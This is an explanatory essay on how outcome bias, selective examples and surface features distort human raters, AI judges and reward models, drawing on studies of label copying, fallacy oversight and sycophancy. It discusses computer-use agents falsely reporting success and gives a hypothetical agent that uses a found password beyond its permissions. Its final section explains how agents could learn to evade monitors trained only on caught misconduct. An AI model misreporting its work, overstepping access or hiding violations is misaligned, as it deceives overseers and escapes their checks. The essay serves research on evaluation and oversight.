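A forced choice can exaggerate a small change of opinion, because someone who thinks the two founders are almost equally likely to succeed may need only a slight push to change sides. Participants also had little financial reason to think harder, since Lifchits and colleagues set the chance of a payout at 1 in 500, which made the average bet worth a fifth of a cent. But participants also rated their confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), and the average was 45 for people who had seen graduates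 and −21 for those who had seen dropouts. This difference is large, so the examples did more than sway people who were nearly undecided.

Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. When they explained their bets, at most 3% in any group mentioned this, though others may not have admitted it. Many instead gave causal explanations, such as that graduates are persistent or that dropouts are creative. These explanations were most common, at 66%, in the group that saw no examples, so the examples weren't what prompted people to explain. The examples mainly influenced which side the explanations took. Among people who gave an explanation, 85% of those who had seen graduates explained why a graduate would succeed, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts.

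### When people do correct for a biased sample

People have done better in other experiments. Lifchits and colleagues cite one by Elwin and colleagues (2007), in which people combined selective evidence with beliefs they already held, and one by Hayes and colleagues (2019), in which people allowed for how the sample had been selected. They also cite Koehler and Mercer's 2009 study of mutual fund advertisements and a 2018 study by Tong, Feiler and Larrick as evidence that prompting people to consider what they haven't seen can reduce the bias.

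The most likely explanation for the difference is that people correct well when they have an estimate or a prior opinion to use in place of the missing cases. An investor who sees an advertisement for two funds that beat the market, and stops to think about the company's other funds, can guess that most were ordinary and rate the company lower. People who had seen five graduate founders knew that successful dropouts existed but not how many, and nobody asked them to estimate the number. They probably had no strong prior opinion either, since the group that saw no examples split almost evenly.

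On this account, people can confirm that a sample is biased just by reading about it, but to correct for the bias they have to work out what they would have believed without the examples. Fischhoff's students were trying to do something similar when they imagined not knowing how the war had ended. This explanation fits the results of Lifchits and colleagues, but they did not test it and left the psychological mechanism to later research.

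### How far this applies to people who rate AI output

These experiments involved patients, gambles, wars and founders, so they apply to AI raters only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a rater grades reasoning under uncertainty and knows the outcome. A rater who learns that the update without a backup wiped the shopkeeper's sales records is in much the same position as the Dutch supervisors, but probably has less training in the subject. The loss would very likely lower the grade, even if the instructions asked only about the quality of the advice.

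The analogy is much weaker for mathematics and code. A wrong final answer proves that the solution contains an error, so a rater who then checks the steps more carefully is using the result properly. But a rater who knows that the answer is correct may check the steps less carefully, even when one is invalid, such as crossing out the sixes to reduce 16/64 to 1/4. The chest pain case suggests this, because doctors were more forgiving of poor care when the outcome was good, but a bad step in a calculation is easier to identify than a doubtful medical decision.

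Developers often ask raters to justify their grades in writing. This may catch carelessness, but the medical comments suggest it will not reliably catch outcome bias. A more informative check would be to give two groups of raters the same answers with different results attached and compare their grades. The groups should be separate because raters who see both versions may remember their first grade and repeat it, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did.

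The founder experiment is relevant to training with exemplars, but its numbers shouldn't be applied to raters. Its participants knew nothing about the unnamed founders except whether they had finished college, while a rater can read the whole answer and may notice that it is confident but wrong. Raters also have better reasons to trust their examples. Lifchits and colleagues told people that the founders fitted a story and that counterexamples existed, whereas a trainer presents exemplars as the standard to follow. If the exemplars all happen to be long, a rater who prefers long answers may be doing what the training seemed to require. Even with a note in the guidelines that the examples are selective, such a rater would not know which of their features to disregard.

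## Whether reward models and AI judges learn recorded results and surface features

Models that learn from examples can make mistakes much like those of human raters, though not always for the same reasons. A model given past cases and their decisions may copy the decisions. An AI judge shown a correct answer may miss the faulty steps that led to it. A reward model trained on pairs in which the better answer usually has bullet points may learn to reward bullet points. Researchers have tested for each of these failures, and the results vary a good deal between models.

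### Copying the recorded decision

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave language models written rules, a new request for something like a refund or warranty repair, and three past cases, each with a recorded decision. The models weren't grading AI output, but an AI judge with graded examples in its prompt is in a very similar position.

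The team paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and Apple, and wrote 310 requests. They kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved between a quarter and three quarters of the time when it saw no past cases. For each request, they wrote near-copies with one to five details changed, so that the rules called for approving three of them and denying three others. They showed DeepSeek three cases of one kind at a time and varied only the recorded decisions.

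In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rental runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. The team then added three similar stays that didn't deserve a refund, such as one where guests had used up the hot water by leaving a tap running. DeepSeek never approved the request when all three were marked "deny" and always approved it when they were marked "approve".

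The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate across all 65 requests. Without past cases it was 51.5%.

| Past cases shown | All marked "deny" | No decision shown | All marked "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that deserved denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| Three that deserved approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Averaged over the two rows, changing "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 39.1 percentage points. The effect was positive under all nine policies.

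Copying is harmful only if the recorded decisions are wrong. Three people who hadn't written the cases judged some of the requests and agreed on an answer for 39 of them. DeepSeek matched their answer 20.5 points more often when the recorded decisions agreed with it, and 18.6 points less often when they contradicted it. The gain and the loss were about the same size, so a judge that behaved like this would be only as reliable as whoever graded its examples.

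Warnings reduced the effect somewhat. It fell from 39.0 points to 21.8 when Yao and colleagues added a sentence saying that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria determine the decision, and to 29.1 with a direct instruction not to rely on past decisions. More than half of the effect remained with either wording, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that the first is better. In a separate test with invented policies, letting the model reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

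*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that when an AI judge saw an earlier score for the item it was grading, its own score moved towards that one. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect on the model and task used to test them.

Yao and colleagues ran the same 65 requests through three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and three of OpenAI's GPT. In the table, the label effect is the change in approval when the recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve". The facts effect is the change when cases that deserved approval replace cases that deserved denial, with no decisions shown.

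| Model | Label effect (points) | Facts effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 | −27.2 |

In both families, the label effect is smaller in larger models, and the team detected no positive effect in Opus, Terra or Sol. With a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only on the rule that made it a close call, Sol moved 7.9 points away from the recorded decisions. Labels can still influence decisions on individual requests when their average effect is near zero. With that second set, "approve" labels raised Opus's approval of 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

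The larger models may also have had an easier task. The team chose requests on which DeepSeek was uncertain, but Sol matched the human answer 94.9% of the time without any past cases. A model is less likely to copy labels when it is already confident in its answer, so Sol might follow them more on requests where it is less confident.

### How strong examples can make a judge stricter

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect to their labels. With no decisions shown, every model approved fewer requests when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. In the Airbnb example, one of the deserving guests had no running water. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience by comparison, and DeepSeek rejected that request in all six attempts.

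Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be working out what the request lacks by comparing it with a stronger case, which is sensible if the missing detail matters under the rules. Or a strong case may make the model apply a higher standard, as an interviewer might find a candidate dull after meeting a brilliant one. They couldn't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

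If a trainer uses only outstanding answers as exemplars, their grades might make an AI judge more generous to similar answers, while the answers themselves might make it harsher on work that is merely good. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model, but this is a guess, because nobody in this experiment was grading answers.

In one version, a keyword search picked the three past cases from a store of 780, mostly finding near-copies of the request. Even with the right decisions attached, these cases lowered the strongest models' agreement with the human answer, by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol, compared with showing no cases. The human answers are debatable, since the policy didn't directly settle most of the requests, but adding examples clearly doesn't always help.

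DeepSeek copied labels mainly from cases that closely resembled the request. When the team substituted near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to distinguish from chance. A fixed set of examples at the top of a prompt may therefore do less harm than examples chosen for their similarity. Skywork-Reward-V2 chooses its examples by similarity, so wrong human labels could spread to new pairs. In the keyword-search version, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong labels.

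A recorded decision is a grade, not a later result, so none of this is outcome bias. An example of a later result would be the discovery that the guest had faked the video of the shower. There is less evidence on how models respond to such discoveries. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues, who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. It also describes earlier findings on classic cognitive biases in language models as mixed, with patterns that vary by model family and prompt.

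An auditor can't rely on a judge's explanations to reveal such influences. In one attempt where "approve" labels led DeepSeek to grant the hot-water refund, it cited the policy, explaining that the hot water was an amenity "that does not function", and didn't mention the past cases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same problem with labels for date and authorship. AI judges favoured answers labelled as recent. They also ranked answers attributed to an expert highest, followed by those attributed to an ordinary person, an AI and an unknown source. On one set of questions, swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed by 18 percentage points how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the first answer. The judges' written reasons rarely mentioned either kind of label. Similarly, the Dutch supervisors' written comments didn't reveal the influence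 of the patient's fate.

### When a right answer hides bad work

*Fallacy oversight* occurs when a judge ignores faulty steps because the final answer is right. It is the closest equivalent of outcome bias in mathematics, where the solution already includes the result. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff measured it in October 2026 with material from CALM, an earlier benchmark.

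The test in CALM has 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with two solutions that reach the right answer, one clearer than the other. A language model rewrote the clearer solution so that its reasoning was nonsense but its answer stayed the same. The other solution is then better, so a judge that reads the steps should switch to it.

Lukassen and colleagues corrected for judges that change their minds at random. If S is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the rewrite, and C is the share that stay the same when the judge simply receives the original prompt twice, then

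overlooked flaws = S − (1 − C).

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, kept its verdict for 38% of the ruined solutions. It repeated its verdicts 97% of the time, so it would have kept about 3% by chance even if it had detected every flaw. Subtracting those, it missed about 35% of the flaws.

The other judges did much better. GPT-4o overlooked 1 in 100, Claude Haiku 5.5 overlooked 2, Qwen3.8-27B 4, Claude Sonnet 5.5 5, GPT-6.1 Sol 7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 10. Eight *typed decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing text, overlooked between 1 and 12. Newer judges have no clear advantage, since GPT-4o overlooked the fewest of the six but dates from 2024, while the other five date from 2026.

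These low figures offer limited reassurance because the flaws were absurd. One ruined solution to a problem about the price of a pen divides by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale and subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that catches this may still miss a subtler fault, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The judges could also compare the ruined solution with a sound one, which a judge grading a single answer can't do.

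Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, class fallacy oversight as an error caused by a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, not as a bias. They reserve "bias" for cases in which an irrelevant feature changes the verdict. For subtle mistakes they are probably right, and the remedy is a more capable judge. But a judge that could have found the mistake and stopped looking because the answer was right has a different problem, closer to that of the doctors who forgave poor care when the patient recovered. The test with absurd flaws can't measure how often that happens. A better test would use mistakes that each judge can find when it checks the steps without knowing whether the answer is right.

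A judge also has to recognise that an answer is right before it can overrate the answer for being right. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked six AI judges to rate answers that were known to be correct. The judges gave them 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases when they could see the benchmark's own answer, but in only 73.3% when they couldn't. Seeing what other AI agents had said about the question also changed the ratings of the same answer, raising them for some judges and lowering them for others. When a judge can't tell how something turned out, it can give too much weight to what others claim about it.

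### False reports of success

The clearest evidence of this comes from computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. Developers often have another model read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 runs across websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57% of the runs had failed.

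The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Accepting an unfinished task as complete accounted for two thirds of all the judges' errors and was every judge's most common mistake. The judges wrongly accepted about three runs for every one they wrongly rejected, though the ratio was two to one among the strongest judges. Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model and one of the most lenient judges, caught only 46% of the failures.

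Sun and colleagues then collected 284 especially difficult runs, 70% of them failures. Many were *false successes*, in which the agent claims in its closing message that the task is done when it isn't. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7%, the score a judge would get by rejecting every run, and the average judge got 52%. Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5% of these failures. The difficult set overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use, because most of its runs had divided the human labellers.

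Sun and colleagues think judges accept false successes because they rely more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. When they removed the agent's written thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than changed when the same judge was run twice with some randomness. Judges were also worse at catching failures that showed up only on the screen than planning failures, which tend to be visible in the text.

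That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing the text removes the list of actions as well as the claims of success, and the actions are legitimate evidence. When the team removed only the agent's thoughts and kept its actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points. The most direct test would be to delete or reverse only the closing claim.

The judges in *OSReward* believed that failed runs had succeeded. This differs from outcome bias, which means giving too much weight to a known result. Telling the judges to ignore results would not help, because their job was to determine the result, and they needed to check it more carefully. If a developer keeps the runs that a lenient judge accepted as training examples of success, some of those examples will be failures.

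The human labellers for *OSReward* counted a run as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it in the software. The judges' instructions contained the same rule. It guards against lucky successes, and few datasets are this strict. "Success" therefore depends partly on how the agent worked.

For the 440 successful runs, people also rated how well the agent's actions had served the purpose of the task. AI judges did badly at this and tended to give almost every run the top rating. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% on a measure where giving every run the top rating would score 50%. This looks like a halo effect, but because all these runs were successful, the judges may simply be generous or poor at rating this quality.

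### Features that accompany the preferred answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrite that version to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore model rewrites that differed mainly in that feature. People cast three votes on each pair, and four reward models and three AI judges also compared the versions.

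The models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The higher figure for lists doesn't indicate a worse bias, because people liked the lists too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model disagreed with the human majority. The reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs for list formatting, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, the models and the human majority disagreed 39.4% of the time. Flattery affected the AI judges more than the reward models. The judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people.

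The reward models had all learned from the same preference pairs, so the team looked there for a cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

It may seem odd that such a slight tilt towards jargon could produce a strong preference, but the Bradley-Terry formula shows how. If a feature wins 54.4% of comparisons and nothing else differs, it adds

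ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

points to an answer's score. In most pairs other differences are much larger, and 0.18 points rarely decides the matter. But if two answers are identical apart from the jargon, the one with jargon always scores higher, so a reward model that has copied the annotators' mild tendency perfectly will choose it every time. Part of the apparent exaggeration is therefore what one would expect from a model that turns probabilities into firm choices.

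That can't be the whole explanation, because people in the new experiment tended to dislike the features. Across the five, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. In the original pairs, jargon probably came with real expertise, and annotators chose the expertise. The rewritten answers had the jargon without the expertise. People could tell the difference, but the reward models often failed to detect it. A rater who had seen ten excellent answers that all happened to be long might similarly mistake length for quality. Tong and colleagues' judge could have learned to favor bold phrasing from citation counts in the same way.

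The evidence that the training pairs caused these preferences is good but not conclusive. Further training on pairs designed to penalise the features weakened the models' preference for all five, so training data can change these preferences. However, the experiment covered only single questions in English, and a rewritten answer may differ from the original in unintended ways.

### Endings that are missing from the data

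The pairs in that study included losing answers as well as winning ones. Driving offers an example of what a model learns when one kind of ending is almost absent. A *driving world model* generates video of what will happen next on the road from the current view and a planned path. A self-driving system can use it to evaluate several plans before choosing one. The videos that train these models come from ordinary driving, where collisions are rare and a human driver usually brakes in time. They therefore include some dangerous moments, but almost all of these end safely.

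*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage of 100 real crashes. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In the other scenes, the car carrying the camera often left the path it was supposed to follow, or the other vehicle kept pace with it so that the gap never closed, and in one of Vista's scenes a van disappeared.

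The Wisconsin team trained a third model on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and accident videos, and it generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It did so much less often when the driving was safe. On 50 safe clips from the same source as the accidents, it generated a collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of routine city driving, no model exceeded 1%.

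The difference affected which plan the system chose. In six trials, the team moved a pedestrian dummy into the path of a research van and had the system choose whether the van should continue or brake. Before the dummy began to cross, the system was always right when using Vista and right 90% of the time when using the new model, when its only errors were choosing to brake unnecessarily. Once the dummy was crossing, the system chose to brake every time with the new model but only 30% of the time with Vista, because Vista's videos often showed the van driving on without getting any closer to the dummy.

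The comparison doesn't isolate survivorship bias, because the new model also had a training objective that gave extra weight to nearby road users, and its accident videos came from the same collection as the test scenes. Still, the objective alone is unlikely to explain a rise from about 10% to 86%, and the low rate of false alarms suggests that the model learned what an imminent crash looks like.

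The world model did part of an evaluator's job by predicting what each plan would lead to, although it isn't a reward model. An AI judge trained on advice that always turned out well could make a similar mistake. If every example of a software update without a backup ended with the data intact, those examples would give the judge no reason to predict a loss. Unlike Vista, though, a language model will also have been trained on other text that describes lost data.

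### Where newer judges do better

The October 2026 comparison by Lukassen and colleagues shows that judges have made more progress in ignoring some irrelevant features than others. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond those expected by chance, when the team altered something that shouldn't have mattered. The last column covers five judges from 2026.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
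|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

The order of the answers now has almost no effect on the 2026 judges' choices. The judges no longer reward padding and now penalize it, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a reader minds padding. They also mark down answers with invented citations, which may be right because the sources didn't exist.

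Judging solutions by their emotional tone is harder to defend. The judges mostly assessed a good solution less favorably when it was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the newer judges did no better than GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues warn that the rewrites may also have made the solutions less clear. If tone itself caused the effect, a judge can misjudge good work because it doesn't sound the way good work usually does, and removing the judge's preference for length wouldn't fix that.

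A newer model is not necessarily a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight judges from two Chinese model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax. Bias towards padded answers measured 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which were more accurate. But no MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it, and the latest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

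Reward models have also become less sensitive to surface features. Zhou and colleagues took the HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons, added a feature such as formatting or a confident tone to the worse answer, and removed it from the better one. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Averaged over nine features, 20.6% of an older Skywork reward model's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 11.4% for each of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models. For a confident tone, the rate fell from 21.6% to 6% or 7%. For attractive formatting, it fell from 46.8% but remained high, at 20% to 22%.

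Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement to larger and better-filtered training data. The filtering probably matters more, since adding pairs that share a bias doesn't remove it, but the comparison can't separate the two effects. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the improvement. Another reward model of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, was right on 83.1% of the unaltered pairs, and one of the newer Skywork models was right on 83.0%. But when the features changed, the first model lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts, about twice as many as the Skywork model.

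## What such errors do to the feedback that trains and tests AI systems

Raters who learned from long examples can pass a preference for length to the reward model, and through it to the language model. Even a slight preference can grow in the process, and hiring more raters doesn't remove it.

### From a few examples to a trained model

Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's raters learned from examples that all happened to be long. When two answers are equally good, these raters choose the longer one 65% of the time, while the other raters choose it 50% of the time. Across the dataset, the longer answer wins 53% of such comparisons.

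Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the same numbers for a different cause. They suspect that distressing work changes what raters prefer, though nobody has measured the size of this effect in a real system. Their arithmetic also applies to anything else that pushes a group of raters in one direction, including shared examples.

To reproduce the 53%, a reward model must score the longer answer higher by

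ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12 points.

Ideal training multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. When λ is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 3.3. If the model would otherwise have produced the two answers equally often, it now produces the longer one in about 77% of the cases where it gives either. This example shows how training can amplify a slight preference, but real training only approximates the ideal, so the usual effect may be larger or smaller.

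### Why more raters don't help

The error from random disagreement shrinks as a dataset grows. If independent raters compare two answers, the share choosing the longer one has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 raters and 0.16 points with 100,000. The three-point tilt towards longer answers is the same size in both cases, and the larger dataset only measures it more precisely.

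Raters who trained together may not be independent either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula, the Kish design effect, to show what this costs. If raters work in groups of n and their judgments have a correlation of ρ within each group, the number of raters is worth only

number of raters / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are worth about 48. The correlation doesn't cause the tilt, but it makes the average less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI output.

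An error that raters share can increase the agreement between them, which developers often treat as a sign of good data. Suppose each rater's score is quality plus b times length plus random noise, where quality, length and noise are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. All raters have the same b, but the noise differs between them.

| Weight on length (b) | Correlation between two raters | One rater's correlation with quality | Correlation of 100 raters' average with quality |
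|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The raters who most strongly prefer longer responses agree with each other the most and judge quality the least accurately. Averaging the ratings of 100 such raters hardly improves accuracy.

Checking whether raters are consistent over time won't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person will grade the same answer the same way next month, and so look reliable, while measuring something other than what the developer intended. Comparing groups of raters can expose such differences in interpretation, but if everyone learned the criterion from the same exemplars, all the groups may interpret it the same way.

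The usual test of a reward model can miss the error too. Developers check how often the model picks the preferred answer in pairs left out of its training. If the same raters labelled both those pairs and the training data, copying their bias raises the model's score.

Even when the test labels are sound, a reward model's accuracy may reveal little of the harm done by errors in its training labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on public preference data after randomly swapping the winner and loser in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu then had the models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the pairs swapped, the chosen answers were no better than randomly picked ones, although the corrupted model's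 own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

Wu's description of such damage as invisible to standard accuracy tests is fair for light corruption, but with half the labels swapped, accuracy fell to chance, which a developer with good test labels would notice. The swaps were random, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a shared bias. It does suggest that reward models can rely more on visible features, such as answer length, when labels contain little information. The correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

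### What selection does to a biased score

Developers can also use an evaluator without any further training, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and some visible correlate are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is

score = quality + b × correlate.

The largest of 100 random draws from such a curve averages about 2.51. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the top score averages 2.51 × √(1 + b²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + b²) of any score comes from quality, so the top-scoring answer has an expected quality of 2.51/√(1 + b²). Its expected correlate is b times as large.

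| Weight on the correlate (b) | Quality of the chosen answer | Correlate of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

An evaluator that gives the correlate twice the weight of quality loses more than half of the possible improvement. Luck with a standard deviation of 2 would cause the same loss in a single round of grading. Averaging 100 independent grades would reduce the luck and raise the quality of the chosen answer from 1.12 to 2.46, but averaging 100 evaluators with the same preference for the correlate would leave it at 1.12.

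Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises quality to 1.72 and the correlate to 3.44. The biased evaluator is still useful, because the chosen answer is much better than a typical one. It becomes useless or harmful when answers with more of the correlate tend to be worse. If quality and the correlate have a correlation of −0.5 and b is 2, the chosen answer is no better than average, although its correlate is 2.17 above average. A stronger negative correlation makes the chosen answer worse than average.

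Agreeing with a mistaken user is a plausible case, because the agreeable answer is also wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They collected 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it for each prompt, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

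The team then had a different model answer the same prompts and used a reward model to pick the best of several attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the chosen answers endorsed the user's error more often on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The model also agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

A score that favours agreement will predictably select agreement, so the more useful findings are that so many prompts had this problem and that scores measured on one model's answers predicted what would happen with another's. The experiment didn't change how any rater had learned the job, so it supports the later steps from exemplar to model but not the first. Shapira and colleagues do cite earlier work that found raters more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs.

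Their mathematics also shows that light optimisation changes how often a model agrees in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is how often it agreed beforehand. For the same gap in scores, a model that agreed half the time changes about 25 times as much as one that agreed 1% of the time. If a model almost never produces a fault, selection has few faulty answers to favour, so it amplifies the fault very little.

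A feature that training rewards in one model can persist in later ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless verbal tic through several versions of ChatGPT. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language, and this reward tended to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in them.

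The tic also became more common in answers that didn't use the personality. OpenAI then found many creature words in the examples it had used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse model outputs in this way, and when they do, the outputs that a biased reward favoured become training examples for the next model.

### When risky conduct ends well

In safety grading, a good result can be especially misleading, because most risky conduct does no harm on any one occasion. A *near miss* is a case that ended well but could easily have ended in harm because of the conduct in it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success,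 and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt the situation was safer but hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so their choice is harder to defend as a sensible response to new evidence. This also suggests that telling raters the odds may not be enough, because people can feel safer without changing their estimate of the odds.

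Whether a near miss makes people less cautious depends on its details. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people considering how to respond to a hurricane threat were less likely to protect themselves if they had read about an earlier near miss that did no damage than if they had read about no near miss. A near miss with prominent signs of harm didn't have this effect. A research abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) describes the error as interpreting near misses as "disasters that did not occur".

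A rater who reviews an AI agent's work can face much the same situation as in these experiments on space missions and storms. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to correct some prices. The agent has permission to read the stock database but not to edit it. It finds the owner's password in an old file, logs in, corrects every price and reports that the job is done. The report is true and nothing has gone wrong, so a rater may well give full marks. The agent's log shows no damage, which makes it more like the harmless hurricane than the one that left visible destruction.

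Assume that one such login in fifty damages the data. The evaluator gives 1 point for a finished job, 0 for stopping to ask permission, and −P for damage. The average reward for using the password is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × P.

If the evaluator penalises only damage, training will favour the unauthorised login over asking unless the penalty is more than 49 times the reward for success. An evaluator that penalises the login itself can correct the agent every time, including in the 98% of cases that end well.

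Choosing examples because they ended well makes that less likely. If a trainer picks completed jobs without checking how the agent got access, some of the highly graded examples will contain conduct like this. A run of harmless cases would not show that the conduct was safe, either. If each unauthorised login has a one-in-fifty chance of doing damage, there is a 67% chance that twenty in a row do none.

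Near misses can be valuable training material when their labels reflect the danger. According to University of Michigan Engineering (2026), researchers got better results when they trained self-driving systems on crashes and near misses together than on crashes alone. Near misses were also about a thousand times more common than crashes in their simulated tests. But in these near misses the vehicle had avoided a crash by manoeuvring, while in Dillon and Tinsley's cases chance had prevented the harm. An evaluator should reward a driver who brakes in time for a child in the road, but not one who speeds past just before the child steps out. Neither case ends in a crash, so the evaluator can't distinguish them by outcome alone.

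### Learning from misconduct that someone caught

A developer can collect only the examples of bad conduct that somebody noticed, so an evaluator trained on those examples learns what detected misconduct looks like.

Suppose an AI agent exceeds its permissions in 1,000 runs. In 200 of them it leaves obvious traces, such as error messages or deleted files, and in 800 it leaves almost none. Staff catch half of the obvious cases and 2% of the others. They then have 100 obvious cases and 16 others, so obvious cases make up 86% of their examples but only 20% of the misconduct.

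Suppose an evaluator trained on this collection catches 95% of obvious violations and 10% of inconspicuous ones. If the developer tests it on similar detected violations, it catches about 83%, but across all 1,000 runs it would catch only 27%. Training an agent against this evaluator would discourage obvious violations while leaving most of the reward for inconspicuous ones. The agent could then become better at avoiding detection, even if nobody intended this and the agent had no plan to deceive.

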